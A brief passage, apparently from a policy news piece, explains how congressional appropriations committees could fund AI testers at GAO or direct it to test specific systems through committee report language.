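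Democrats will control both appropriations committees from January 2027. They could try to add money for AI testers to GAO's budget, though the president would have to sign the bill. They can also direct GAO to test a particular system without the president's signature, by putting the instruction in the committee report that accompanies a bill. A Senate committee ordered the Pentagon review this way.
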